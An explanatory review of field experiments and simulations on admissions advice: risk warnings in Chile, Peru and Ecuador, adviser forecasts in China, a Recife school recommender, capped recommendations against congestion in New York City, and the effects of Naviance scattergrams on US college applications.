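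The pop-up warning led 21.6 per cent of families to add schools to their applications. In an earlier review of 241 similar light-touch policies, only three changed the behaviour of a larger share of people. The families who added schools because of the warning cut their risk of not getting a place by 15.5 percentage points, or 58 per cent. Averaged over everyone who saw the warning, the reduction was about 3.3 points.

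The children of families who responded also enrolled in better schools, where pupils' test scores rose faster (by 0.10 standard deviations) and teachers earned 12 per cent more. These schools were 54 per cent more likely to charge a monthly fee, but the effects were large for both richer and poorer families.

Arteaga and colleagues also tested whether any prompt would have worked. In several randomised trials, parents ignored messages that encouraged them to add schools but did not mention their risk of not getting a place. Requiring families to list more schools worked no better, because many of the children who got places this way did not take them up. Parents apparently need a reason to resume their search, but search properly once they have one.

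In New Haven, Connecticut, the warning came by email with a link to a simulator where parents could try different lists. Near the risk cutoff, 13.8 per cent of applicants lengthened their lists and cut their risk by 42 per cent. A nudge without risk information again had no effect.

### Peru and Ecuador

Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating at Scale*, tested the idea in Tacna, Peru, and Manta, Ecuador, where families were using centralised admissions for young children for the first time. Near the 30 per cent threshold in Tacna in 2022, the warning changed families' lists by about the same amount as in Chile in 2020 (estimates of 0.35 and 0.34), though the Peruvian sample was far smaller.

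In the randomised part of the study, every applicant at risk received a link to a report card, and for a randomly chosen group the report card also recommended ten nearby schools they had not listed. The researchers drew up a list of ten for everyone, including families who never saw it, so they could count how often people chose those schools without a recommendation.

In Peru, 14 per cent of the parents who opened a card without suggestions added a school that would have been suggested to them, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw the suggestions. Showing the list did not significantly raise the share of parents who added any school, so its main effect was on which schools they added. This is steering in the sense used here, and it helped slightly, cutting the average risk of getting no place from 37.6 per cent to about 34.6. The effect on enrolment in the suggested schools was too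 small to distinguish from chance. Telling parents how popular or oversubscribed each school was made no further difference.

In Ecuador the suggestions had no clear effect, and the researchers offer several explanations. They could send WhatsApp messages to only 22 per cent of the families they wanted to reach, and the warning appeared only inside the report card. Families had fewer schools nearby, and those in Manta had never been able to choose a school before. The recommender also had little to add, because 86 per cent of the parents in Ecuador who added a school without seeing any suggestions picked one that the researchers would have suggested. With only two cities to compare, nobody can say how much each explanation mattered.

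In surveys in both places, at least three-quarters of respondents believed that adding schools to a list lowers the chance of getting into the first one, which isn't true under deferred acceptance. A risk warning may not correct this belief, and a parent who holds it has a reason that seems sensible for ignoring the advice.

### Forecasts with a human adviser

In 2017, applicants in Ningxia, China, could apply to four selective colleges, with six majors at each, and had only a few days to choose after their exam results came out. In *Personalized Advising for College Match*, Ye (2022) found that rural students there entered less selective colleges than urban students with the same scores, and that about 40 per cent of the gap was associated with how well students balanced ambitious and safe choices in their lists.

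Ye worked with the provincial education department to text 5,647 randomly chosen students an offer of free personal advice over WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Two expert advisers ran the service, helped by a machine-learning model that Ye had trained on the previous year's applications to forecast a student's chance of admission to each college and major. The advisers used the forecasts to suggest a short list and then to check the student's own list. Another 5,370 students were offered general tips of the sort that commercial consultants sell. The remaining 43,038 formed the control group.

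Only 3.6 per cent of those offered personal advice, about 210 students, received it, partly because students first had to prove their identity and fill in a ten-minute survey. The colleges of those who received advice were 0.6 standard deviations better on an index of college quality, enough to move a student from the middle of the range to roughly the 73rd percentile. Averaged over everyone offered advice, the gain was only 0.022 standard deviations. This intention-to-treat effect is the better guide to whether the texts were worth sending.

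Much of the larger gain came from students who took a college place that year instead of repeating the last year of school to retake the exam. Ye counts repeating as a poor result, and for many students it probably is, but some choose to repeat and do better. Among students admitted to a college, the estimated gain in college quality was 0.26 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

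Ye found no sign in students' college lists that the advisers had changed their preferences. Advised students did not shift towards particular kinds of college or major, but they chose a more sensible spread of colleges and ranked them in a better order. Rural students gained more than urban ones. The general tips did not improve admissions and may have done some harm, since students who received them seemed more likely to repeat the year.

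The forecasts mostly let each adviser help about five times as many people. In 2016, without the model, six advisers helped 119 students, with gains that Ye judges similar. In 2017, with the model, two advisers served 213. In a second experiment, in 2020, Ye asked 2,542 high-school graduates from across China to draw up a college list for an imaginary applicant. Tips on strategy alone did not help. Tips together with the previous year's admission scores raised the share whose list would have won a place from 45 per cent to about 66. Adding the model's sorting of colleges into ambitious, suitable and safe made no significant further difference. Participants mainly lacked the admission data, although the algorithm's own list beat every human entry.

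### Recife: a recommender that most families ignored

The simplest test of a recommender, in Recife, a large city in north-eastern Brazil, had disappointing results. In *The Promise and Limits of Digital Nudges*, Elacqua, Kutscher and colleagues (2025) added a strip of suggested schools to the city's online application form for 2023, which appeared once a parent clicked on a school. One random group saw schools within three kilometres that were in the top 40 per cent for quality, another saw the nearest schools regardless of quality, and a third saw no suggestions. The analysis covers 8,631 primary-school applicants, 58 per cent of them from families on the federal register for social programmes.

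In 76 per cent of cases, the first school on the quality group's strip had a higher score than the one the parent had clicked. But neither strip changed the average quality of the schools that families listed, how far away they were, or how many there were. The only significant effect was that children in the quality group were 2.6 percentage points less likely to get a place at any school on their list than those in the control group, of whom 50.4 per cent got one. Elacqua and colleagues urge caution about this effect, since places also depend on priority rules and on other families' lists. The trial was large enough to detect moderate effects on quality, so a small sample alone does not explain the null result.

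In a survey after the deadline, 75.6 per cent of responding parents said they had settled on one school before visiting the platform. Fewer than a third of parents responded, but parents' behaviour was consistent with these answers. On the platform, 99 per cent visited only once, typically for about three minutes, and 73.5 per cent listed a single school. Until 2022 the city had allocated places on a first-come, first-served basis, so parents had been right to apply quickly.

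### Did the advice help the families who followed it?

The abstract of the Recife study is more positive than its main results because it cites "meaningful positive effects" among families who used the recommendations. In the quality group, 14 per cent of families listed at least one suggested school. These families chose better schools than the control group did and were more likely to get a place.

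These gains do not show causation, as the researchers say later in the paper. Some of the quality gain is almost automatic, because families who followed a suggestion were adding a school from a strip of high-scoring schools. They also listed more schools, about 2.5 each against 1.3 for other families, and a longer list gives an applicant more chances of a place. Many of these families might have found good schools without any help.

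The problem shows in the other 86 per cent of the quality group, who ignored the suggestions and were 5.4 points less likely than the control group to get a place. It is hard to see how ignoring a strip of schools could hurt anyone. Counting the followers separately probably took the keenest families out of the treatment group, while the control group kept its own. Adding the two parts back together shows this. Followers were 14.4 points more likely than the control group to get a place, so the average is 0.14 × 14.4 − 0.86 × 5.4, or −2.6 points, which is the overall effect.

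If the strip made no difference to families who took none of its suggestions, the whole average effect comes from those who took some, and dividing it by their share gives the effect on them. Calculated this way, the effect is a small gain in the quality of the top school listed, which could easily be due to chance, and a loss of almost 19 points in the probability of getting a place, with a wide margin of error. The first-grade applicants, whom the researchers had expected to be more open to suggestion, did not choose better schools either.

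The same method produced Ye's figure for students who took up the advice. It gave a large gain there because students offered the advice did better on average than those who were not, even counting the 96 per cent who never received any. In Recife the offer produced no average gain.

### What the successful tools had in common

Another large campaign failed in the United States, where most colleges handle their own admissions. *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a trial involving 785,000 low- and middle-income students with scores in the top half. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, gave some of them guidance on finding colleges and encouraged them to apply widely. Some also received text reminders or application fee waivers. The campaign did not change college enrolment,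 apart from a tiny improvement in college quality among Black and Hispanic students. With so many students in the trial, chance is not a plausible explanation for this result.

The best-supported explanation for the difference is personal detail, because several trials varied it directly. Parents in Chile and New Haven responded to warnings about their own risk of not getting a place but ignored general encouragement. Students in Ningxia gained from advice about their own scores but not from general tips. The Recife suggestions were also personal, since the software chose them by home address and grade, but they gave no information about the list the family had already made. Hearing about a better school nearby gives a parent no reason to reconsider if she likes the one she chose and expects to get in. Yet about half the applicants failed to get a place at any school they had listed. A warning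 about that might have led more of them to change their lists than the strip did, but the trial did not include one.

Timing probably matters as well. In Chile the forecasts reached applicants who had submitted a list and could still change it, so they had a specific list to check and a deadline for checking it. The College Board had no submitted list to work from. In Recife the suggestions came during a three-minute visit that most parents never repeated. Still, families in Ecuador got their report cards six days before the deadline and mostly did nothing, so good timing is not enough. The evidence on timing is also weaker, since it comes mostly from comparing countries. Chile's school system did randomly send some families an extra, earlier text message, which strengthened the response, but this may be because they got more messages rather than because they got one earlier.

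Advice inside the application form helps if people can't easily skip it. Chile's pop-up appeared as parents were about to submit. In 2022, more than 70 per cent of applicants never opened the emailed link to the college website. Recife's strip was inside the form, but parents skipped it. An earlier experiment on the same platform put the better schools at the top of the main list, which changed choices, especially among first-grade applicants living near the best schools. A further trial is under way in Bogotá, Colombia, in 2026–27.

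## What happens when many students get the same advice?

Most of the trials in Chile, Peru and China measured how advice affected the students who received it. But a popular programme has a fixed number of seats, so when one applicant gets in because of advice, another loses a place. If software steers too many students to the same programme, even those who follow the advice can have a lower chance of admission, a problem researchers call congestion.

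### A worked example

A hypothetical high-school programme has 100 seats, ranks applicants by grade group and breaks ties by lottery. In a normal year, 60 students from the top group and 90 from lower groups apply. All 60 top-group applicants get in, and lower-group applicants take the other 40 seats. Forecasting software would correctly predict that one more top-group applicant is almost certain to get a place, because she would be one of only 61 top-group applicants for 100 seats.

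Now a recommender finds 400 more top-group students who live nearby and had not planned to apply, and tells each that she is almost certain to get in. If 20 per cent of them apply, 80 join the usual 60, so 140 students compete for 100 seats and each has a 71 per cent chance. If half apply, 260 students compete and the chance falls to 38 per cent.

| Share who follow the advice | Top-group applicants | Chance of a place | Recommended students who get in | Usual top-group applicants who miss out |
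|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 140 | 71% | 57 | 17 |
| 50% | 260 | 38% | 77 | 37 |

The forecast was correct for any one student acting alone but became wrong because many acted on it. Applicants who never saw it also lost places. At 20 per cent take-up, 17 of the usual top-group applicants lose their places, and the lower-group applicants who used to fill 40 seats get none.

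Under deferred acceptance, a failed recommendation at the top of a long list may do a student little harm. It does more harm if she believed the forecast and left off a safer choice. Families may also stop trusting later forecasts. New York City's school system was so worried about losing that trust that it made reliable forecasts a condition of working with Chiang and colleagues. Their study is the most detailed treatment of congestion in school recommendations.

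### Undermatch in New York

Since the 2024–25 round, New York City has shown each high-school applicant a forecast of their chance of admission to most programmes. High means at least 99 per cent, Low means under 1 per cent, and Medium is everything between. Grades matter a great deal at selective programmes. Chalkbeat's *How the NYC high school admissions process sorts kids by race, poverty* (2024) reports that Black, Latino and low-income students were more than twice as likely as their counterparts to be in the city's lowest grade group. Lottery numbers matter too. Gould (2026), in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'*, describes a Brooklyn 13-year-old whose number put 86 per cent of applicants ahead of her. Her mother, a technology executive, toured 27 schools in six weeks to find good ones that might still admit her, but many parents could not take that much time off work.

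A 2026 study by Kenny Peng and others, summarised by Chiang and colleagues, found that Black, Hispanic and low-income students in New York City undermatch more often. In that study, students undermatch when they do not apply to a programme that would have admitted them, was at least as close to home, and did better on measures such as selectivity and academic performance. The gaps were largest among students with the most competitive applications. Research reviewed in *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) attributes part of the racial difference in New York applications to mistaken beliefs about school quality, and part to families not knowing that certain schools exist.

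A list of good schools could fix those problems. *Leveling the Playing Field for High School Choice* (Corcoran, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in 165 high-poverty middle schools in New York City. Students in the treatment schools received a one-page list of nearby high schools with graduation rates of at least 70 per cent, and they were more likely than students in the control schools to end up in higher-performing schools.

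Everyone at a middle school got the same list of programmes. The designers of such a list must either include only programmes that admit almost anyone or accept that many students will apply and be rejected. If they define a good programme strictly, the list of safe options is very short. Of the 56 programmes that Chiang and colleagues first considered, 28 had any spare seats, and only 4 gave at least half of the targeted students a High chance of admission.

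### If every suitable student got every suitable suggestion

Chiang and colleagues called a high school high-performing if at least 95 per cent of its students graduated in four years and it passed thresholds for college readiness and safety. About 16 per cent of schools qualified. They then selected 240 middle schools that had sent fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils to such schools. These 240 supplied a third of the city's incoming high-school students but only 11.5 per cent of those at high-performing schools. Yet more than half of their pupils had a High chance at at least one of the 56 programmes within 45 minutes of home.

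The researchers simulated what would happen if each of those pupils were told about every such programme, using the lists that 72,197 students had submitted in 2024–25. They assumed that a fixed share of the roughly 11,400 eligible pupils would put one suggested programme, chosen at random, at the top of their list, and then reran the assignment. At 20 per cent take-up, 7 of the 56 programmes accepted fewer than 80 per cent of the applicants whom the city had told they had a High chance. At 50 per cent take-up, 15 did.

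Personal forecasts still helped a good deal. When the researchers simulated sending each middle school one common list of all nearby high-performing programmes, 41 of the 56 programmes rejected more than half of the applicants who followed it, compared with 5 when the suggestions were personal. (Corcoran and colleagues' lists covered less competitive schools, so this is not a verdict on their experiment.)

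The failures fell mostly on students with few good programmes nearby. Among followers with only one suitable programme, 51.6 per cent got into it, while 91.3 per cent of those with five or more got into the one they added. Where students have few options nearby, the same advice sends more of them to each programme. If 400 students share one option and a fifth of them follow the advice, 80 apply to the same programme. If they share five options and each follower picks one at random, about 16 apply to each. In New York, 1,304 of the eligible students had just one suitable programme, Bronx Latin, the only one in the Bronx. A recommender meant to help students with poor access to good schools would therefore have most often misled those with the poorest access.

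### Capping the recommendations

To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues limited how many students could receive a recommendation for each programme. Their method runs as follows:

1. List every acceptable pairing of a student with a programme. The student must attend a targeted middle school that has sent very few pupils to that programme, live within 45 minutes of it and have a High chance of getting in.
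2. Give each programme a provisional cap on recommendations.
3. Share out recommendations among last year's applicants within those caps, assume that a certain share follow them, and simulate the assignment.
4. Check each programme. If too few of its High-chance applicants got in, lower its cap. If there is room to spare, raise it. Go back to step 3 until no cap changes.
5. When this year's students start applying, share out real recommendations within the final caps.

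The invented programme has room for 40 more top-group students, so the cap on recommendations is 40 divided by the expected take-up. That gives 200 recommendations if 20 per cent of students are expected to follow them, or 100 if 40 per cent are. If the cap is set at 100 but only 10 per cent follow the advice, it places 10 students when it could have placed 40. If the cap is set at 400 because take-up is expected to be 10 per cent, but 40 per cent follow the advice, 220 students compete for the 100 seats and fewer than half get in.

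Caps alone do not settle who gets the recommendations. Handing out as many as possible could give one student five and her neighbour none, so the researchers instead maximise

√k₁ + √k₂ + … + √kₙ

where k is the number of recommendations that each student receives. Two students with one recommendation each add 2 to the total, while one student with two adds only 1.41. The rule therefore gives as many students as possible a first recommendation before anyone gets a second. The researchers prove that any formula with diminishing returns of this kind has the same solutions. In practice, Bronx Latin's recommendations go first to students who have no other option.

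The table shows their simulations at 20 per cent take-up.

| Method | Recommendations sent | Students who got any | Followers who got in | Places gained at a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, shared out evenly | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

With the full method, the success rate among followers with one suitable programme rose from 51.6 to 76.2 per cent. At 50 per cent take-up, however, it produced slightly fewer places than having no caps (2,515 against 2,589). The main benefit of caps, which cannot add seats, is that the forecasts stay roughly accurate.

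They also protect only students with a High chance. In the 20 per cent simulation, the average programme's acceptance rate for Medium-chance applicants fell from 63.8 to 49.0 per cent. Of the students who lost a place at one of these programmes, 75.7 per cent qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, a common measure of low income in American schools, compared with 86.1 per cent of the students who took their places. So most of the reshuffling was among low-income students. The newcomers had a better claim under the programmes' own admission rules, which Chiang and colleagues count in the method's favour, though displaced students may disagree.

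### The 2025–26 trial

The city was cautious about the real trial. It covered only 15 programmes, partly because superintendents had to agree to include their schools. None of the programmes was in the Bronx. The researchers set the caps so that at least 95 per cent of High-chance applicants would get in even if 40 per cent of students followed the advice.

The researchers randomised by middle school, emailing the families of none, half or all of the eligible students who had opened an application but not yet submitted it. They sent the emails to parents in up to 12 languages on 30 October and 19 November 2025, before a 4 December deadline. Each email named one or more recommended programmes. Families in the control group could look up the same facts themselves. The researchers ran the same allocation on the control group to find out which programmes those students would have been recommended.

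| Outcome | Control (822 students) | Emailed (444 students) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed a recommended programme | 10.5% | 16.4% | 0.011 |
| Got a place at a recommended programme | 3.3% | 5.6% | 0.071 |
| Listed any of the 15 programmes | 29.6% | 36.5% | 0.104 |
| Got a place at any of the 15 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0.344 |

If the emails had made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in listing a recommended programme would be about one in a hundred (the p-value), so the emails very probably changed some applications. Most students who listed a recommended programme got into one they had ranked higher, and so did not end up in the recommended one.

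The evidence on places is weaker. The gap in the second row is about 10 extra students, and its p-value ranges from 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the statistical model. Students who received the emails did not get into schools with detectably better graduation rates. The trial was also too small to detect whether the emails worked better for some groups than others. Only a much longer study could show whether the students who switched were better off, and the researchers acknowledge that a place at a recommended programme is not necessarily a gain for the student.

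At middle schools where only half the eligible students got emails, the students left out were about 8 percentage points more likely to list a recommended programme than students at schools where nobody got one. Those who did get emails were only 2 points ahead of their classmates, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial understates the effect of the suggestions if families passed them on, but it may overstate the effect if these schools differed from the others from the start.

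No emailed student was rejected by a recommended programme. This is encouraging, but only 25 students were considered for one, since the rest either didn't list one or got in somewhere they preferred. Even if the true rejection rate were 11 per cent, a group of 25 would have no rejections about one time in twenty. The control group, which got no recommendations, had one rejection among 28.

More importantly, the trial was too small to cause congestion. Those 25 students were spread over 15 programmes, fewer than two per programme. The caps also barely limited the recommendations, since emailed students qualified for 1.65 programmes on average and received recommendations for 1.60. The trial was a good test of whether personal emails change applications, but the evidence that caps prevent congestion comes from the simulations.

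A larger trial would have trouble measuring congestion by comparing emailed students with a control group. If emailed students took seats that control students would otherwise have had, the gap between the groups would widen and the advice would look more effective than it was.

### Why forecasts go out of date

Caps depend on forecasts, which depend on who applies. In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) explain that a machine learning model trained on last year's decisions reflects last year's competition, so a student it predicts will get in may be rejected against this year's applicants.

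How much one additional applicant changes other applicants' results depends on the admission rule. If a school takes the students with the highest grades, the newcomer can displace only the admitted student with the lowest grades. If it fills half its seats by English scores and half by maths scores, who loses a place depends on which subject the newcomer is good at. Dong and colleagues define a rule's variability as the number of admitted students who could be the one displaced, and its instability as the number of other applicants whose results one newcomer can change. For example, a music programme might want equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fill the leftover seats with bassists. One more cellist may take a bassist's seat and let the programme admit a violinist it had rejected, who takes another bassist's seat, so three other applicants' results change.

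Dong and colleagues tested this on 199 New York programmes. They applied fixed admission rules to the real applicants of 2021 and 2022, so that only the applicants changed. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, then replaced those applicants with 2022's a tenth at a time. Accuracy barely fell for programmes that rank everyone in a single queue, but it fell further for programmes with several queues, such as those that admit separately from high, middle and low grade groups. Where seats were limited, the models got worse even at predicting the 2021 students they had learned from, because those students now faced different competitors. The single-queue result also overstates the accuracy of any forecast made before the deadline, because these models ranked the complete set of applicants, which nobody has while students are still choosing.

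New York's own forecasts avoid part of the problem by simulating the published admission rules, but the city still has to assume who will apply. Chiang and colleagues found that a simulator built on the 2024–25 rules reproduced 98.2 per cent of that year's results but only 88.6 per cent of the next year's. When they recalculated the 15 caps with the newer applications, the caps, which averaged 144, changed by an average of 48, and four fell to zero. Those four programmes already had too many applicants to meet the 95 per cent target, even without further recommendations. The researchers suspect the causes include changes in seat numbers and gaps in their data on family income. The forecasts may also change who applies, since every family can see them and a High label is a reason to apply.

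### When congestion should be small

Advice causes little congestion if the programmes have spare seats, if few students follow it, or if it sends them to different places. The New York emails posed little risk of congestion because most families did not follow them. In Chile's college admissions, congestion did not cancel the gains of applicants who opened the national website in 2023, though that comparison cannot show how many others lost places as a result. However, Chiang and colleagues cite evidence of congestion from Chile's school system, and a study of online advice for job seekers in which the gains shrank as more people received the advice.

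Differences in students' tastes also help spread them across programmes. According to *How Similar Are Students' High School Choices?*, New York students' lists differ greatly even within one middle school, although some demographic groups' lists are much more alike. A recommender that judges every programme on the same few measures can fail to use this variety. The New York emails did not take students' interests into account, and in a small survey after the trial, the most common reason families gave for not adding a recommended programme was that its subject area did not suit their child. Matching recommendations to students' interests would probably make the advice more useful and spread students out.

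Even well-managed advice is limited by the number of seats. Chiang and colleagues estimated that 873 of the 4,982 eligible students could have got into the 15 programmes in 2024–25 if everyone had followed capped recommendations, compared with the 42 who did get in. That is a large increase, but more than four-fifths of eligible students would still have had no place at any of them. Jennifer Jennings, a sociologist who worked on the 2018 experiment, compared the city's system to musical chairs in an interview with Gould, and argued that its complexity distracts parents from demanding more good schools. Using New York data, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026) conclude in *Who Gets What in Education* that even sophisticated ways of reassigning students among existing high schools would raise achievement only modestly, because the most effective schools have few seats, and that replacing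 low-performing schools would achieve about as much.

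## Does showing students the results of earlier applicants raise or lower their ambitions?

New York and Chile can forecast a student's chances because their admission rules are public and an algorithm applies them. Selective American colleges make their own decisions and consider sport, music and family ties as well as grades, so there is no rule to simulate. Many American high schools instead use Naviance, software that charts how earlier applicants from the same school fared. More than 40 per cent of American high-school students had access to it when Christine Mulhern first studied its effects.

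Mulhern found that Naviance led more disadvantaged students to enrol in four-year colleges. A larger study later found that Naviance made high-scoring students apply less ambitiously. Both findings are probably right, though the size of the second effect is uncertain.

### How to read a scattergram

Both studies concern Naviance's scattergram, a chart of one college's past decisions. Each dot is an earlier applicant from the student's own high school, plotted by grade-point average (GPA, usually out of 4) on the vertical axis and SAT or ACT entrance exam score on the horizontal axis. The dot's colour and symbol show whether the college accepted, rejected or waitlisted the applicant. According to Hobsons' *The College Search Reference Guide* (2018), the student's own data appear as a light blue circle. Two lines mark the average GPA and test score of the accepted applicants.

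About half of accepted students fall below those lines, which are easy to mistake for entry requirements. Suppose 30 students from one high school have applied to a college, with these invented results.

| GPA | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90–4.00 | 10 | 5 |
| 3.70–3.89 | 10 | 4 |
| 3.50–3.69 | 10 | 3 |

The line marks the average GPA of the 12 accepted students, about 3.8. A student with a 3.75 is below it, yet four of the ten applicants with grades like hers got in. She would learn more by counting the accepted and rejected dots near her own circle than by looking at the line.

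The dots showing earlier applicants' results can also mislead. Students report their own results, and *How to use Naviance*, a post on the college-counselling blog Apply with Sanity, argues that they under-report rejections. That would make colleges look easier to get into than they are. Students also cannot tell that an accepted applicant with low scores was a recruited athlete unless the school has chosen to add that detail.

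### Only colleges that earlier students chose

To protect applicants' anonymity, high schools set a minimum number of past applicants that a college must have before Naviance shows its scattergram. The minimum can be anywhere from one to ten (Sullivan, 2019, *Naviance Wields Much ‘Power and Influence’ in College Admissions, Harvard Researcher Finds*). In the district studied in *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (Mulhern, 2021), the minimum was five, and students could see scattergrams for 47 colleges on average. The United States has about 2,600 four-year colleges.

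The colleges a student can examine therefore depend on where her older schoolmates applied and how many of them there were. Suppose 1 per cent of graduates from each of two high schools apply to the same distant college each year. A school with 500 graduates a year reaches the minimum of five applicants in one year, while a school with 100 needs five years. If the smaller school displays only the last four years of data, its students never see the college's chart.

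This could matter most for talented students from poor families. Hoxby and Avery, in *The Missing One-Offs* (2012), describe a group of high-achieving, low-income students who apply to college much as other low-income students do. They tend to live in small districts and are unlikely to meet an older schoolmate who attended a selective college. If no one from their school has applied to a selective college, their Naviance account will have no scattergram for it.

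The rule can also reinforce itself. If having a chart attracts applications, colleges above the minimum collect more dots, and the gap between them and colleges below it widens. Mulhern told Sullivan that the restriction "definitely pushes students to attend the same colleges as their predecessors", but added that the problem eases as schools gather more data and more colleges pass the minimum. The menu of colleges has a similar but milder bias, because it shows how many students from the school have applied to each one.

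### What happened when a college became visible

The minimum number of past applicants required for a chart also provides a natural experiment. A college with five past applicants from a high school is about as popular there as one with four, but only the college with five has a chart. Researchers can therefore estimate the chart's effect with regression discontinuity, the method Arteaga and colleagues used to study warnings to parents in Chile.

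Mulhern studied a mid-Atlantic district with 10 to 15 high schools and about 4,000 graduates a year, over its first three years with Naviance. Students were 20 per cent more likely to apply to a college if they could see its scattergram. For public colleges in their own state, they were 53 per cent more likely to apply and at least twice as likely to enrol. These are relative increases from a low base, because few students apply to any one college near the minimum number of past applicants needed for a scattergram to be shown. If 2 in 100 would have applied without a scattergram, a 20 per cent increase makes it 2.4 in 100. The study also provides little evidence about the big state university, which has hundreds of past applicants and would have a scattergram whatever the minimum.

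Students responded most when the chart suggested they would probably get in. They preferred colleges whose accepted students were similar to them, and lost more interest in a college the further they stood above its accepted students.

Black, Hispanic and low-income students responded most. They were 55 per cent more likely to apply to a college when they could see its scattergram, according to *How to use Naviance*, which summarises Mulhern's 2019 working paper. Each additional relevant scattergram for an in-state public college raised their enrolment in four-year colleges by 2.3 percentage points. Some would otherwise have gone to a two-year community college, and students who start at a four-year college are generally more likely to finish a bachelor's degree.

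This may be because these students had fewer other ways to learn that a college would admit someone like them. *Personalized Information and College Choices* (Mulhern, 2020) also studied the influence of school counsellors and older siblings, and there too information made the most difference to low-income and minority students.

### The pull of the average line

Mulhern also tested whether students misread the average lines. A college's GPA line can be 3.7 at one high school and 3.8 at another, because it averages only the students admitted from each school. A student with a GPA of 3.75 would be above the line at the first school and below it at the second, though the line does not affect the college's decision.

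In Mulhern (2018), *How Student Misinterpretation of College Admissions Data Reduces College Aspirations*, students just above the GPA line were 10 per cent more likely to apply than students just below it. Being above the line raised the probability of attending an elite college by 2.2 percentage points and the average annual earnings associated with the college a student attended by $1,814. The line had its largest effect for elite and out-of-state colleges that had received few applications from the district, about which students had little other information.

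The 2019 working paper found a similar gap of 8 per cent at the GPA line, but none at the SAT line. Mulhern suspected this was because students can find colleges' SAT standards in many other places. That fits the idea that the line misleads students mainly when they have no other information to check it against.

### High achievers at 220 schools

The larger study is Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues (2023), *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching*. The researchers sent public records requests to 50 large school districts to find out which high schools had adopted Naviance and when. They matched the answers to records from the Common App, an online application that nearly 1,000 colleges accept. The data cover 70,900 students at 220 public high schools, who sent 366,697 applications from the 2014–15 through 2019–20 admissions cycles.

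The researchers sorted colleges into five tiers of selectivity and students into five matching groups by test score. A student undermatched if every college she applied to was in a lower tier than her own group. The top group had about 17,000 students, roughly a quarter of the sample, who scored at least 29 out of 36 on the ACT or the equivalent on the SAT. These students undermatched if they applied to no college in the top tier.

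The share of these high achievers who undermatched rose from 15 per cent before their schools adopted Naviance to 24 per cent afterwards, a relative increase of about 54 per cent. The estimated effects for lower-achieving groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

The Hechinger Report incorrectly reported that 24 of every 100 high achievers applied to the most competitive colleges before the scattergrams arrived and 16 afterwards. In the study, about 85 of every 100 applied before and 76 after.

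Tomkins and colleagues then adjusted for high school, test scores, grades, race, gender, parents' education and use of a fee waiver, which is a sign of low income, and found that the odds of undermatching rose by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2. Odds are the ratio of students who undermatch to students who don't. A rate of 15 per cent is odds of 15 to 85, and multiplying those odds by 2.1 gives a rate of 27 per cent, which is less than double.

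Students' lists also grew by about one college on average, so Naviance seems to have led students to add less selective colleges and drop some of the most selective ones. Among high achievers, the highest graduation rate of any college on a student's list fell by about 2 percentage points, and the highest teaching budget per student fell by about $7,000. The average loss in graduation rate is modest, but most students' lists still included a top-tier college, so the loss may have been much larger for those who dropped all of them.

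Undermatching rose most at the lower end of the top group. Before Naviance, Florida students with an ACT score of 31 (among the top 5 per cent of test-takers) undermatched about as often as those with a 35. Afterwards they did so nearly twice as often. This is consistent with the average lines putting students off, since a 31 is more likely than a 35 to fall below the average for a very selective college.

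Another pattern in Florida suggests that students' choices also depended on which colleges were visible. One top-tier college, previously the third most popular among high achievers, dropped out of their top ten, while less selective colleges in the state moved up. High achievers may have shifted towards colleges that were popular in their school as a whole.

### How much of the rise was due to Naviance?

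The study compares students before and after their schools adopted Naviance, with no control group of schools that didn't adopt it. Schools adopted it in different years, which helps, but most of the districts bought it in 2016 and none of the three main models adjusts for the calendar year. Some of the rise could therefore come from other changes around that time.

One possible explanation is the SAT, which the College Board redesigned in 2016. Students tended to score higher on the new version than on the old one. Unless the researchers' conversion to ACT scores fully allowed for this, some students would have entered the top group only because of the new scoring. They would count as undermatched while applying to the same colleges as before, and most of them would be near the bottom of the group, where the rise was largest. But the new scoring should probably also have raised undermatching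 in the next group down, where the researchers found little change. Repeating the analysis on students who took only the ACT would help settle the question.

The Common App records could also mislead because they leave out applications sent by other routes. A local college that began accepting the Common App during those years would seem to have suddenly become popular.

Undermatching is a rough measure of lost opportunity. The study's definition uses test scores alone, but the colleges in question reject many students with excellent scores. A student with an ACT score of 29 and middling grades may have given up only a slim chance of admission. Tomkins and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on where students enrolled.

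Changes over time cannot explain Mulhern's results at the GPA line, however, because they come from comparing similar students on either side of it. Both studies found that Naviance deterred students from selective colleges. The evidence for a deterrent effect is therefore good, but the estimate of its size, 54 per cent, is much less certain.

PowerSchool disputes that there is any deterrent. It told the Hechinger Report that 38 per cent of the six million applications passing through its platform each year go to "reach" colleges, where admission would be difficult, and that such applications are increasing. But that share doesn't show how many students apply to no college at their level, which is what the researchers measured. If 100 high achievers each sent ten applications, and 76 of them sent five to reach colleges while the other 24 sent none, reach colleges would still receive 38 per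 cent of the total. The company's figure also covers only schools that have its software, so it cannot show what students would have done without the software.

Most of the half-dozen counsellors interviewed for the same article had not noticed high achievers becoming discouraged, and one said that students apply to too many dream colleges. These impressions deserve some weight, but the effect would be hard for a counsellor to notice. It amounts to nine extra undermatched students per 100 high achievers, or about two per 100 applicants, and a student who leaves a college off her list does nothing to draw attention to it.

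### A higher floor and a lower ceiling

Mulhern found gains and Tomkins and colleagues found losses, but for different students. A student with average grades can see from the chart that a state university accepted people like her, and apply there when she might otherwise have chosen a community college. The chart can also lead a student with excellent grades to leave a famous college off her list because her circle falls just under the line.

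The Common App data could not have shown the gain, because they include only students who applied to at least one college through the form. A student whom a chart persuaded to apply to a four-year college for the first time would be missing from the "before" group. Mulhern's data showed both effects within one district.

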